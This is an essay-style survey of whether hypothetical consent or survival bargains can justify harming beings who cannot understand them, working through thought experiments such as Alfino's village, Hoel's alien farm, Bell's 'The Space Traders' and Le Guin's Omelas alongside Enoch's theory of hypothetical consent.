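# Whether hypothetical consent or a bargain can justify harming beings who cannot understand it

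## What consent does, and who cannot give it

Some people argue that it is permissible to harm a being that never agreed to the harm, because it would have agreed, or because it got its life or safety in exchange. They usually have farmed animals in mind, but the reasoning extends to infants, people with profound cognitive disabilities and anyone else who cannot understand a deal. Gonzaga University's one-paragraph sketch, *Consensual Canabalism as a thought experiment*, describes a human community that could not survive alone where it lives. A superior species offers to care for the community in return for taking its eldest members for food. The community might rationally accept, and on this view people who keep livestock on similar terms may have a similar defence. A survival bargain is a real or imagined deal of this kind, in which a stronger party keeps weaker beings alive, or brings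 them into being, and may later use or kill them.

The villagers in this story can understand the offer, think it over and turn it down, but a hen cannot. Philosophy Now's *Why An Alien Invasion Is No Argument For Animal Rights* makes the same objection to stories of alien conquest, which put humans in the animals' place but leave them their human minds. Those stories are meant to argue against using animals, but the objection also applies to arguments for using them. How much the difference matters depends on what the villagers' consent would do.

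### A power to waive a right

People have rights over their bodies and belongings, and these rights place duties on everyone else. Consent, as Dougherty explains in *Consent* (2021), releases people from such duties. A patient who agrees to surgery frees the surgeon from the duty not to cut her. A boxer who climbs into the ring does the same for his opponent, and a car's owner for the friend who borrows the car. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, calls this the exercise of a normative power, meaning an ability to change what others may do by choosing to change it. If the owner later objects that her friend drove the car, the friend can answer that she said yes, and her complaint is gone. (A complaint, here, is a moral objection that a particular being has, on its own behalf, to how it was treated.)

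Consent waives only the rights of the person who gives it. A man who lets his neighbour light a bonfire on his land cannot fairly complain about the ash, but the family downwind still can. Consent also does not always make an act permissible overall. Enoch gives the example of someone who thinks boxing is wrong as a practice. That person may deny that the boxer's consent makes a punch permissible, but still think it is a less serious wrong than a punch in the street, or a different kind of wrong.

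In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) traces the force of consent to autonomy, the value of shaping one's own life. Someone whose agreement made no difference to what others may do with her body would not be shaping a large part of her life. Enoch admits that this explanation is very close to what it explains.

### When a "yes" counts

Medical ethics has worked out the conditions for valid consent in most detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the person must have the capacity to decide, have the relevant information and choose voluntarily. A. John Simmons adds two more conditions in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998). The person must intend to consent and so to alter the moral relations between the parties, and the content of the agreement must be acceptable. Most legal systems, for example, will not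 enforce an agreement to become a slave or to let someone kill you. Because of this last condition, the village's contract may be unable to bind even a clear-headed elder who signs it.

Of the conditions for valid consent, freedom from pressure is the hardest for survival bargains to meet. Enoch notes that a victim who hands a robber his wallet, even eagerly, gives the robber no right to it. Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than she is, or than she should be, unless she consents. The superior species makes no such threat, since the villagers were going to die anyway. But the villagers have no decent alternative, and some writers think this alone undermines consent.

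The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives reason to doubt that consent fails whenever a person has no good alternative. A rich patient whose only alternative to an unpleasant drug is death can surely still agree to take it. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American military doctors could permissibly amputate the legs of patients who agreed, although those patients had no better option. One proposal is that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly reduces a person's options, as a robber's demand does and a surgeon's offer does not. By that test, a species that finds a starving village may obtain valid consent, while a species that first burned the village's fields may not. The test does not settle the matter, however, because investigators who give a life-saving drug to poor patients whether or not they join a risky trial seem to leave those patients freer to refuse than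 investigators who make the drug conditional on joining. A species that could feed the village unconditionally, but asks for its elders in return, resembles the second group.

### Actual, tacit and hypothetical

Actual consent is permission that a being really gives. It can be express, like a signature or a raised hand, or tacit, when a person chooses to stay silent or do nothing in a setting where everyone understands that as agreement. A patient who watches the nurse approach with a syringe and does not protest consents tacitly. The idea of tacit consent is easy to abuse, because staying somewhere can be misread as agreement. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume made the classic objection to the idea that people accept a government by remaining in its territory. He argued that one might as well say a man freely accepts a captain's rule by staying on a ship, even though he was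 carried aboard asleep and would have to leap into the sea and drown to leave it. People could make the same mistake about an animal that stays near the farmer who feeds it.

Hypothetical consent is permission that a being did not give but would have given under stated conditions. Enoch begins with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. She would have agreed if she had been awake, and this seems to matter to whether the doctor may go ahead. In another case, a walker is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and a bystander who does not share his language holds him back. The walker objects, but he would not if he knew the bridge was unsafe. Critics reply that the power to consent changes nothing unless someone exercises it, just as water that would have been there does not quench thirst.

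The phrase "would have agreed" covers several different claims, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates them by what each one imagines:

| What the claim imagines | Simmons's term |
|---|---|
| What fully rational persons would agree to | Ideal |
| What real persons could or would have agreed to, had someone pressed them for an answer | Counterfactual |
| What real persons would have agreed to, had they been able | Dispositional |

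Simmons thinks that only a dispositional claim, such as the one about the unconscious patient, justifies an act by consent. He thinks that someone who says any rational creature would accept an arrangement is really saying that the arrangement is good, and that nobody's agreement adds to that.

A guardian who decides for a being that cannot decide for itself makes an actual decision, but it is not the being's own. Ancestors have a weaker claim than guardians to decide for others. Simmons holds that our forebears could not possibly have had the authority to consent for us, so even if the first villagers freely accepted the bargain, their acceptance does not count as their great-grandchildren's consent.

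### Who cannot understand a deal

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person cannot make a decision if she lacks even one of four abilities: to understand the relevant information, to retain it, to use or weigh it, or to communicate her choice by any means. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding at all. By this test, to decide about a survival bargain, a being would have to understand that its keeper will one day kill it, and what would happen if it refused.

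Four kinds of being fall short of this, and they do so in different ways.

An unconscious adult could make decisions before she lost consciousness and may be able to again. Because she has values and commitments, there is a definite answer to what she would say. Enoch compares her with a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions. Survival might be equally good for both, yet it seems to make some moral difference that one would have agreed to a transfusion and the other would have refused.

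An infant has no commitments from which others could infer what it would agree to. It will probably grow into someone who can judge what others did to it, and parents often rely on this when they agree to a vaccination. But an adult's later approval does not waive the rights that person had as an infant, and if the bargain kills the infant, there will be no adult who might approve.

Some humans have such profound cognitive disabilities that they have never been able to understand a deal and never will be. Other people therefore have no earlier opinion to respect or later one to wait for, but they can know what the person enjoys, fears and resists.

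Animals, like this last group, have neither a past nor a future opinion about bargains. But no member of their species makes bargains, so we can't work out what a pig would think of one by imagining it with the usual abilities of a pig, which it already has.

Animals understand some of their choices. Pepper and Healey, in *Interspecies Justice*, point out that competence varies with the decision: a person can be fit to drive but not to prove theorems. A dog knows quite well what is at stake between a walk and the couch. On their account the dog still cannot consent, because consent requires knowing that one has a right, knowing that one can waive it, and intending to give permission by doing so. They grant that whether animals meet these conditions is ultimately an empirical question, but think it unlikely that many have the necessary concepts. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding,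 Communication, and Consent*, set a more lenient standard, requiring only that a person understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. A dog that brings its lead to the door still fails the first of these conditions.

The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks a dog can consent to a walk. He counts its enthusiasm as consent and its sitting down in the heat as withdrawal. Pepper and Healey respond with the example of a patient who fears for his life and wants an operation but refuses it for religious reasons. The surgeon may not operate, so wanting something must be different from permitting it, at least among adults. They describe the dog's behavior as assent and dissent, which are signs of willingness or refusal from a being that cannot consent in the full sense. A walk is also an easier example than farming, because a pig may understand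 that it is being fed without having any idea that it will be slaughtered.

### Harm, rescue and creation

The other half of the argument concerns benefit, which depends largely on which outcomes are compared. The most common definition of harm is comparative. In the version Unruh gives in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, someone suffers a harm if and only if an event occurs without which she would have been better off. Someone can be harmed in one respect and still benefit overall. For example, a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal may be better off overall because of her bonus, even though her ankle hurts.

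McMahan (2012), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, compares this definition with two others. One compares a person's condition after the event with her condition before it. Under the other, what matters is only whether the event puts her in a state that is bad in itself. An amputation that saves a patient's life shows how the definitions differ. In one respect she is worse off than before, and lacking a limb may be a bad state to be in, but she is better off than she would have been without the operation, because she would have died. The comparative definition also has problems, for instance with omissions. A man is worse off for not receiving a gift, but that doesn't mean anyone has harmed him. It is still the usual starting point, and it easily explains why death is a harm, since death takes away the good life one would otherwise have had.

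Suppose that a villager would have starved at 30 without the superior species' care. With that care, she lives until the species kills her at 60, but she would have reached 80 if it had spared her. She gains 30 years compared with no bargain and loses 20 compared with care and no killing. A defender of the bargain cites the gain and a critic cites the loss. Both figures are correct, and arithmetic alone cannot settle which comparison should decide what the species may do.

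In another version of the story, the species grows the villager from stored cells instead of finding her, and again kills her at 60. She still loses twenty years, but she no longer gains thirty, because without the species she would never have existed and so could not have starved at 30. McMahan argues that existence cannot be better for a person than never existing, because never existing would then have to be worse for that person, and there would be no one for whom it was worse. He does think that creating someone can be good for her if her life is worth living, meaning that the good in it outweighs the bad for her. He calls this an existential benefit, in contrast with ordinary benefits, which go to people who exist or will exist regardless of the act. Once it is settled that a particular person will exist, we can again compare the lives that person might have, and a life of eighty years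 is better for that person than a life of sixty.

A stronger party that rescues a being can say in its defense that the being would have been worse off without help, while one that creates a being can say only that the being now exists and has a life that is good for it. Farming mostly involves creating animals, although people often defend it as if it were rescue.

### Three claims that people run together

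A defender of a survival bargain may be claiming that the weaker beings agreed to it, that they would have agreed, or that they gained from it overall. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one can be true without the others.

Someone has agreed to something only if they actually gave permission, at some time and under conditions that made the permission count. A person can agree to something without benefiting from it. A boxer who leaves the ring with a damaged eye still agreed to the fight. Animals and infants have given no such permission, so it is false to say that they agreed.

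The claim that a being would have agreed to something is about what it wants or values, under conditions that the speaker has to state. The being need not gain from the agreement, since a woman in a coma might well have agreed to give her brother a kidney. For a hen, the conditions are hard to state. The hen as it is cannot consider the offer, and a hen that could consider it would have a very different mind, with wants that nobody knows. The Gonzaga University sketch tries to solve this problem by appealing to the desire to go on living that animals show in their behaviour. That behaviour is good evidence that they want to live, but it does not show that they would accept slaughter as a condition of living.

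The claim that a being gained overall is about its welfare and does not depend on anyone's agreement, real or imagined. A Christian Scientist may gain from a transfusion that she would have refused. The claim can be plainly true of a rescued animal. For an animal that a farmer bred, it can mean at most that the animal's life was good for it, which depends on how the animal lived.

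## Thought experiments about stronger beings who offer survival at a price

### A village that pays with its elders

Mark Alfino, who teaches philosophy at Gonzaga University, wrote the sketch of the village. He explains on a class page, *Ethical Treatment of Animals*, that he wrote it for a seminar in which philosophy majors study thought experiments as a method. He offers the village as a model for a "custodial ethic" behind animal farming, roughly the idea that people may use animals because they also look after them.

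Alfino concludes that the Gonzaga University sketch supports a welfarist position, which accepts the use of animals but demands that people treat them well. He does not think it supports a liberationist position, which would end the use altogether, or the way American industry raises most meat, because those conditions often leave animals no room for natural behaviour. He bases this limit on what the villagers would accept. They might rationally let the superior species eat them, but they would not let it torture and degrade them in the meantime. If it did, they might rationally seek liberation.

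The sketch is vague about who accepts the deal. Alfino writes that the community might consent, but only its eldest members die. A woman of 25 would get decades of food and safety in exchange for the last part of her own life. For the oldest man in the village, the deal may mean death within the week. He might agree for the sake of his grandchildren, but he would get almost nothing himself. If he refuses and his neighbours outvote him, they have traded away his life.

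A defender could revise the story to exempt everyone who is already old, or to let each adult sign only for herself. Either change makes the deal much easier to accept, but neither helps the children who grow up under it, who never signed and will eventually learn what happens to their grandparents.

### Aliens who raise humans for food

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel tells a harsher story in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Aliens with a taste for human flesh kidnap some people from Earth and raise them as livestock on the aliens' planet. The humans live "free-range" and can mix with one another and get on with their lives for 20 years before the aliens kill them for food. An alien politician who worries about the humans can either keep the system and improve it, with a quicker death, better living conditions or a longer life, or end it. If she ends it, the humans will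 die out within a generation because they cannot survive on that planet by themselves.

Hoel finds it natural to choose reform. He appeals to longtermism, the idea that future lives carry moral weight. If the system ends, millions of humans who would have lived on the alien planet never will. He doubts that oblivion would be better for them even if their lives held more suffering than happiness. He supports this with a joke in which a utilitarian with an axe hunts people with chronic back pain because their pain will outweigh their pleasure, and they run away shouting that they choose life.

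The joke is good evidence that living people usually want to stay alive, even in pain. It is much weaker evidence about people who do not exist yet, because they are in no danger. Most of the millions in the politician's calculation do not exist yet.

Hoel then turns to farms. Far fewer pigs and lambs would exist if people stopped eating them. He asks how the animals would vote on the politician's two options if they could signal a preference, and guesses that they would rather be born and eventually eaten than never be born. He used to try this argument on vegetarians at college, and he says none of them had a good answer. Years later he found the philosopher Nick Zangwill defending the same argument in print. Yet Hoel is uneasy with it, writing, "It seems a horror to exist solely at the largess of our appetites". He says the argument has left him unsatisfied for essentially his whole life,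 though he could never pinpoint why.

Part of the trouble may be that the thought experiment allows only two options. Aliens who can feed a human for 20 years can presumably feed one for 80, and aliens who carried people away from Earth could carry them back. The humans die out only because the aliens will not look after anyone they cannot eat. If alien voters would never pay for a sanctuary or a return voyage, reform may be the best policy the politician can get through. But it doesn't follow that the aliens who eat the humans do nothing wrong. Similarly, a politician in a slave state might have good reason to back a law that limits whipping if abolition had no chance, but her vote would not make slavery permissible.

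A blog post in reply, eigenposts' *Against a more-than-usually-persuasive argument for eating meat*, objects that a shopper, unlike the politician, cannot reform or abolish the livestock industry and can only decide whether to give it money. The post also draws unwelcome conclusions from Hoel's reasoning. If what matters is that as many beings as possible get to be born, then farmers should breed as many animals as they can, even if they kill most of them as babies, and human birth control would be wrong.

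Hoel has an answer to the part about babies. He ultimately holds that people should eat animals whose lives were good enough to be preferable to not living, and an animal that dies in its first hour has hardly had such a life. This standard is stricter than his earlier doubt about oblivion, and his answer depends on it. It still gives him a reason to want ever more animals with decent lives, and by the same logic ever more humans.

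One of Hoel's readers raises the familiar objection that the captives in such stories keep their human minds. The reader points out that physicists went on doing physics and composers went on composing even in prisons and concentration camps, and we picture Hoel's captives doing the same. The reader then imagines people who sit on a sofa all day, chewing and staring into the middle distance. They don't talk and have no interest in culture or company. Occasionally they get up, mate indifferently on a nearby sofa and return to their own. If someone prods them with a stick, they only move away. The reader is not sure that anyone would want to keep such a society going. If that is right, our wish to save the captives comes from what humans do with their lives, and it may not carry over to cattle. But the people on the sofa are a poor comparison for cattle, because cattle do take an interest in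 one another.

Hoel's ideal is to eat only old animals. He says he would pay three times the price for a tough steak from a cow that had lived long and happily. In the alien story, the equivalent is that the aliens harvest humans at 60 and allow them a good deal of autonomy until then. Hoel calls this version "orders of magnitude more ethical". With good enough alien medicine, he thinks, life there might have some advantages over life on Earth, though the average man would lose about twelve years. He does not think it would be a better world than ours, because freedom and self-determination have a value that no sum of happiness and suffering captures. But he expects most people would choose certain death at 60 over never being born.

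Readers can use the change from 20 to 60 to find out what they object to. Those who object to how short and poor the captives' lives are should find the later harvest far better, while those who object to the aliens' claim to decide when a human dies will find that little has changed. A captive who is 59 will also probably compare her death with turning 61 rather than with never having been born.

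### What could we say to them?

Another thought experiment leaves out the offer. Aliens far more intelligent than humans land on Earth to eat us. What argument could we give them that would not also apply to our eating beef? People attribute this question to the American philosopher Richard Rorty because one former student, the economist Greg Mankiw, remembers it from Rorty's introductory course, which he took as a freshman at Princeton. In *Richard Rorty*, a blog post written more than thirty years later, on the philosopher's death, Mankiw (2007) recalls a paper topic that was "something like this". He could not remember what he had written, and he does not report what answer Rorty hoped for. He does remember becoming a vegetarian for several weeks, and he admits that he went back to meat because he put the question out of his mind, not because he had found a good response.

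John Harris uses a similar story, closer to farming, to argue against eating meat. He imagines aliens who feel as superior to us as we feel to other animals, and asks whether they would have the right to breed, keep and kill us for food. Animal Ethics' *moral vegetarianism part 10 of 13* (2009) replies that a person can consistently say no and still eat meat if there is a morally relevant difference between humans and animals that does not also separate the aliens from humans. The blog looks for this difference in the concept of a person. For example, if beings were protected because they can make plans and agreements at all, however badly, then humans and aliens would be protected and cattle would not, but newborn babies would also be left unprotected.

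The philosopher Peter Fosl (2007) took up Rorty's question on the website AskPhilosophers. He rejects intelligence as the dividing line because it would allow infants and people with brain injuries to be eaten and might give computers moral standing. He thinks a being deserves protection mainly because it shares, could share or once shared in projects and ways of living that we find valuable and respectable. Humans could point to their sciences, friendships, love affairs and families. Arguing with the aliens might itself count in our favour. We should also show them that these things matter to us, which is how he thinks the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner* establish their claim to exist. A computer that produced art but did not care whether anyone switched it off would have no such claim.

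Fosl's answer covers more beings than a test of intelligence would. A man with dementia once shared in such projects, and an infant probably will. It is less clear whether the answer covers a human who never could, although Fosl says that sharing in projects is the principal mark, not the only one. His answer also depends on the aliens being able to sympathise with us. If they cannot, he concedes, "we're done for", even if we are as intelligent as they are. He does not think his answer separates us from cattle. Research on animal behaviour has persuaded him that cattle have social relationships, fears and enjoyments that matter to them, so he mostly refuses to eat beef, as he would hope the aliens would refuse to eat us.

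Hoel's argument suggests a reply that does separate us from cattle. The humans whom the aliens find on Earth could say that they already existed and owe the aliens nothing, whereas a bullock on a beef farm exists only because people eat beef. But this reply would protect only one generation. If the aliens penned some humans and bred them, the children would owe their existence to the aliens' appetite, just as the bullock owes its existence to ours. Few people would think that the aliens may eat the children but not the parents. Anyone who thinks eating both is wrong needs a reason other than the parents' independence, and may have trouble finding one that doesn't also apply to the bullock.

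Kretz's *The Allegory of the Alien Invasion* tells the story from the captives' point of view. Her aliens keep women pregnant for their milk and confine children so that their flesh stays pale and tender. The humans understand what is happening and constantly object. The aliens, who have telepathy and a language that no human can decipher, don't recognise any of this as communication. They make no offer, so the story cannot test whether a bargain would excuse them. It does add a second way for consent to fail, when the stronger party cannot recognise a refusal or does not care to. A farmer who says that his pigs have never objected might be in the same position as the aliens.

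### Deals in which one group agrees and another pays

In the village, if Alfino lets each adult sign for herself, the people who accept the bargain also bear its harm. In "The Space Traders", a story by the legal scholar Derrick Bell, the harm falls on others. The story began as an exercise for his first-year law students at Harvard. In *Political Reality Testing* (1993), a lecture at Fordham University, Bell retells its main scenes and explains why he wrote it.

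On 1 January 2000, a thousand alien ships land along the Atlantic coast of the United States. They carry gold to rescue the nearly bankrupt government, chemicals to clean up the poisoned environment, and a safe nuclear engine and fuel to replace the country's exhausted reserves. In return, the visitors want to take home every African American. They will not say why, but they promise not to use force and give the country sixteen days to decide. Americans hold a referendum on a constitutional amendment to accept the trade, and 70 percent vote in favour. On the morning of the Martin Luther King holiday, some twenty million black men, women and children stand on the beaches in their underclothes, then board the ships linked by slender chains while armed American guards watch from the dunes.

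The president's cabinet defends the trade with an argument close to hypothetical consent. Nolan recounts in *Bridging Critical Race Theory and Lockean Social Contract Theory* that the Secretary of the Interior says he would sacrifice himself for the country's prosperity, and that every patriotic American would do the same. The Secretary of Defense compares the sacrifice to military service, which a country demands on the assumption that its citizens will respond. He then suggests that citizens of African descent step forward and serve. The cabinet thus moves from what one man says he would accept, to what any decent citizen would accept, to what the state may take from twenty million people who could be asked for their own answer. Nolan objects that the demand lacks reciprocity, because it holds these people to a citizen's obligation to the state when the state never gave them the care and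 security it gave to whites.

Bell was writing about American history. In his lecture he recalls that the framers of the Constitution left slavery in place in order to create a nation, and that the compromise of 1877 gave Rutherford Hayes the presidency and handed the freed people of the South back to their former masters. His students told him that such a blatant trade could never happen again, and he wrote the story in response. But the story also bears on bargains generally. The traders threaten nobody, the country is free to refuse, and the vote follows constitutional procedure. These conditions would help to make an agreement valid if the voters were giving up something of their own. But the majority is selling other people, and a careful procedure does not give it the power to waive their rights.

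Bell complicated the story in a sequel, "Redemption Deferred" (1996). Once the ships have left, the aliens free their passengers, offer them full equality on the new planet and ask whether they want to go on or turn back. So the trade may turn out well for the people America sold. That hardly excuses the voters, who knew nothing of the aliens' plans when they voted.

Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) removes the victim's understanding as well. Omelas is a prosperous city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, whom the citizens keep locked in a filthy cellar room. The child is nearly ten but looks about six, and lives on half a bowl of cornmeal and grease a day. The narrator says that its mind is feeble, perhaps from birth or perhaps from fear and neglect. The terms forbid even a kind word to the child, and if anyone brought it up into the sunlight and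 fed and comforted it, the city would lose its happiness and prosperity that day.

Children in Omelas learn about the child in the cellar between the ages of eight and twelve, and most are furious at first. Over the years, many come to think that freedom would do the child little good, because it is too damaged to know real joy and has been afraid for too long. They use the child's limitations as an excuse to leave it there, although the cellar may have caused those limitations. The child cannot understand the terms of the bargain, but it remembers its mother's voice, and it sometimes asks people to let it out and promises to be good. These pleas are dissent, even if they fall short of withholding consent.

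A few citizens see the child and then leave the city alone, for good. They give up their share of the benefit, but the child stays in the cellar. Le Guin took her theme from William James, who imagined millions of people living in permanent happiness on the condition that one lost soul suffer alone. James thought we would immediately feel that it would be hideous to enjoy happiness from such a bargain. Neither he nor Le Guin suggests that the victim benefits, whereas the beings harmed in the village and on Hoel's planet also receive years of life. The citizens of Omelas can therefore defend the arrangement only by saying that it is worth it for everyone else.

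### The cases side by side

In this table, "danger" means whatever threatens the people in the story and makes a deal attractive or a refusal costly.

| Case | Rescue or creation? | Do those who pay understand? | Who agrees? | Who pays? | Can they leave? | Who caused the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfino's village | Rescue of the founders; later generations grow up under the deal | Yes | The community; Alfino does not say whether elders can refuse | The eldest members | Only to an environment in which they would die | Alfino does not say |
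| Hoel's alien planet | Aliens kidnap the first humans and breed the rest | Yes, if they are like us | No human; Hoel imagines that farm animals would | Every human, at 20 or at 60 | No, they cannot survive there alone | The aliens, who took them from Earth |
| Rorty's question | Neither | Yes, most of them | Nobody, since there is no offer | Whoever the aliens eat | The question does not say | The aliens |
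| "The Space Traders" | Neither for those who pay; the trade rescues the country | Yes, though nobody knows what the traders want | 70 percent of voters | Some twenty million black Americans | No, armed guards stop them | The country, through debt and pollution |
| Omelas | Neither | No | The citizens who stay | One child | The child cannot; the citizens can | Le Guin never explains who set the terms |

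## The view that agreement a being would have given can permit harm

Neither the child in Omelas nor the farm animals for whom Hoel imagined a vote ever agreed to anything. A defender of a bargain with such beings can admit this and argue that they would have agreed. Wennberg (2003), in *Modeling Hypothetical Consent*, notes that such arguments are common in writing on medical paternalism and also appear in court opinions.

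### Where the appeal works best

Few people think doctors wrong an unconscious patient by giving her blood to save her life. If only actual consent could make the transfusion permissible, the doctors would have to let her die. The natural explanation is that the transfusion is permissible because she would have consented to it.

The walker at the unsafe bridge is a harder case because he is awake and objecting. But he wants to get across the river, and he is objecting because he is mistaken about the bridge.

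Benefit alone probably doesn't explain both cases, even though the doctors and the bystander each save a life. The unconscious Christian Scientist's doctors have a reason to hesitate even if she has as much to gain as the other patient, who, unlike her, would have agreed to treatment. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggests that the transfusion would be bad for the Christian Scientist. Enoch replies that it need not be. Her religion may forbid her to accept blood without implying that her life afterwards would be worse, and she might even agree that surviving would be good for her.

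The same reasoning seems to extend to harms that don't benefit the person harmed. Suppose a woman has told everyone she will give her brother a kidney, but falls into a coma the day before she is due to sign the consent form. Taking the kidney may still be wrong, but it seems less wrong than if she had always refused to give it to him. A defender of a survival bargain needs an example like this one, in which a harm that benefits someone else is less objectionable because the victim would have agreed to it.

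### Two objections

The best-known objection to hypothetical consent comes from Ronald Dworkin's essay on John Rawls. Rawls had argued that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", not even a weaker kind. Likewise, a power to consent that nobody has used is not consent. Enoch compares someone who relies on hypothetical consent to a person who wants a medal because she would have won under other conditions.

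*Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark, 2000) describes a man who weeds your garden without asking and then demands $25, because you would have agreed to that price if he had asked. Even if he is right about that, he is not entitled to the money. The keeper in a survival bargain is more like this gardener than like the doctor, because he has done something useful that nobody asked for and now wants something in return. A shepherd who says that his flock would have agreed to be killed in exchange for pasture demands far more than the gardener, and his sheep could not have refused what he provided.

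Dworkin's essay contains a second objection. If I would have agreed to a rule, there must be reasons why, and those reasons may make it fair to apply the rule to me. But then my imagined agreement adds nothing to them. Enoch sets out this objection in five steps and calls it the Transitivity Argument. He uses "Normative Upshot" for whatever hypothetical consent is supposed to establish, such as that the transfusion is permissible, and "Underlying Reasons" for whatever would lead the person to consent.

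1. The Normative Upshot holds in virtue of hypothetical consent.
2. The person would consent in virtue of the Underlying Reasons.
3. "In virtue of" is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the Normative Upshot holds in virtue of the Underlying Reasons.
5. So hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the Normative Upshot.

If the argument is sound, "she would have consented" is just a roundabout way of mentioning that she wants to live, and her wanting to live is enough to justify the transfusion without any appeal to hypothetical consent. Step 2 is hard to reject by saying that she would consent for no reason, since we imagine her awake precisely because people who are awake can respond to reasons. One could instead reject step 3, but Enoch thinks this is hard to accept without some explanation of why transitivity should fail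 here.

Another reply accepts the conclusion and treats hypothetical consent as evidence. A Christian who asks what Jesus would do can take the answer as a sign that an act is right without thinking that it is right because Jesus would do it. Likewise, what a patient would have said may just be a good sign of what there is reason to do. This may fully explain small cases, such as gently touching a sleeping train passenger to wake him at the last stop, but Enoch thinks it is not enough to explain the medical cases.

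Together, the objections create a dilemma, which Enoch bases on a distinction by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Hypothetical consent might matter because it involves the person's will, but she never exercised her will. Or it might matter because it shows that she has good reasons to consent, but then those reasons can justify the harm without it.

### Enoch's answer to the objections

Enoch accepts the first four steps but denies that the fifth follows from them. One fact can depend on another and still explain something. Chemical properties depend on physical ones, but chemistry still explains a good deal in biology. Suppose a substance's solubility in water explains what happens in a cell, and several physical structures would each make it soluble. Saying that the substance is soluble is more informative than describing its actual structure, because any of the other structures would have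 had the same effect. Philosophers call such a property multiply realizable.

Hypothetical consent may be like solubility, which substances can have for different underlying reasons. A patient might have agreed to a transfusion because she fears death, loves life, obeys doctors blindly or wants to finish a philosophy paper. Her doctor doesn't need to know which. If the transfusion is permissible in roughly all the cases in which she would have agreed, and only in those, then her hypothetical consent helps justify it. Actual consent is similar, since a surgeon need not approve of a patient's reasons for signing the form.

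This reply works better for some conditions than for others. When we ask what the patient would say if she were awake, or what the walker would do if he knew about the bridge, their reasons don't matter to us. But when we ask what someone would accept if he were rational, we are already asking what there is good reason to accept, so the Transitivity Argument has force again. (Enoch allows a possible exception if "rational" means only choosing effective means to one's ends.) The claim that any rational animal would choose to be born and eaten is of this second kind, which makes it more vulnerable to the argument.

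Enoch answers Dworkin's objection by asking why we want actual consent. Imaginary water fails because it cannot do what we want water for, but a substitute can be acceptable if it serves the purpose we wanted the original for. Enoch compares patients to work out what purpose consent serves.

### The believer and the man who fears needles

Besides the Christian Scientist, Enoch imagines a man who would refuse a transfusion because needles make him anxious. He considers a conscious and an unconscious version of each patient, and adds a fifth patient who is unconscious and would happily have agreed. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the fifth patient and the unconscious man who fears needles. He is unsure about the other three, but he is sure that giving blood to the Christian Scientist is more troubling than giving it to the anxious man, whether the two are conscious or unconscious.

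This difference is hard to explain. Neither of them would have consented if awake, and we can suppose that both would have consented if fully rational. Later regret does not explain it either, because the difference would remain even if the believer were happy afterwards to have survived. Enoch explains it by how each of them regards their own desire to refuse. The anxious man may see his fear as an affliction and wish he could get rid of it. The believer wants to refuse blood and also wants to be someone who refuses it. Enoch takes this idea of wants about one's own wants from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A desire that a person wants to have in this way is an endorsed desire, and Enoch considers overriding the believer's endorsed desire an assault on her self.

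Autonomy can also matter when no deep commitment is at stake. A father asks for the salt at dinner, and his daughter refuses to pass it because she is worried about his health. He appreciates her concern and has no deep commitment to salt, but it is his body and his dinner. If he insists and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy. Enoch therefore distinguishes the value of non-alienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments, from that of sovereignty, which is having the final say over what is one's own to decide. He returns to this distinction in later work, including *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022).

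| Patient | Response to a transfusion | Which part of autonomy the transfusion threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses | Both |
| Conscious man who fears needles | Refuses | Sovereignty |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse | Non-alienation |
| Unconscious man who fears needles | Would refuse | Neither, to any serious degree |
| Unconscious patient with no objection | Would agree | Neither |

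Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes serve non-alienation as well as actual consent can, but that it cannot serve sovereignty at all. Once the father has decided about the salt, what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. When someone has refused sex, no claim about what she would have agreed to makes it permissible. A dictatorship whose laws fitted everyone's deepest values would still be a dictatorship. By the same reasoning, the cabinet in "The Space Traders" cannot justify the trade by describing what any patriot would accept.

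The unconscious man who fears needles raises a difficulty for Enoch. The man would have said no, yet Enoch allows the doctors to proceed. They seem to be guided by the attitudes he endorses, not by what he would have said. Perhaps, then, his deep commitments alone justify the treatment, and hypothetical consent is again unnecessary.

Enoch tests this with an unconscious, weak-willed Christian Scientist. The patient is as committed as any other believer, but if he had been awake, he would have given in to his wish to live and asked for a blood transfusion. His commitments count against the transfusion, while his hypothetical consent counts in favour of it. Enoch has no firm verdict, but he is inclined to place the case somewhere between the steadfast believer and the patient with no objection, which would mean that both commitments and hypothetical consent count. If someone still insists that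 only commitments matter, Enoch replies that he hardly cares which account is right, because both depend on what the person takes to be a reason. The choice between the accounts matters more for a being that has no commitments.

The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil raises a further complication, which is that someone can mind an act he would have agreed to. For example, you want to borrow a book from the office of a colleague who is away. He would gladly lend it if you asked, but he would resent your taking it without asking. Enoch suggests that in such cases we might ask what the person's ideal adviser would recommend that we do to him as he actually is. An adviser who knew the colleague would presumably tell you not to take the book.

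### Stark's narrower defence

Stark had already defended hypothetical consent against Dworkin, but for fewer purposes. She points out that most moral rules, such as the rule against hurting people, apply whether or not anyone has actually agreed to them. So a theory of morality doesn't fail just because the agreement it describes never took place. If you would have agreed to a rule under suitable conditions, that can give you a reason to follow it of your own accord. A similar argument can show that political principles are legitimate.

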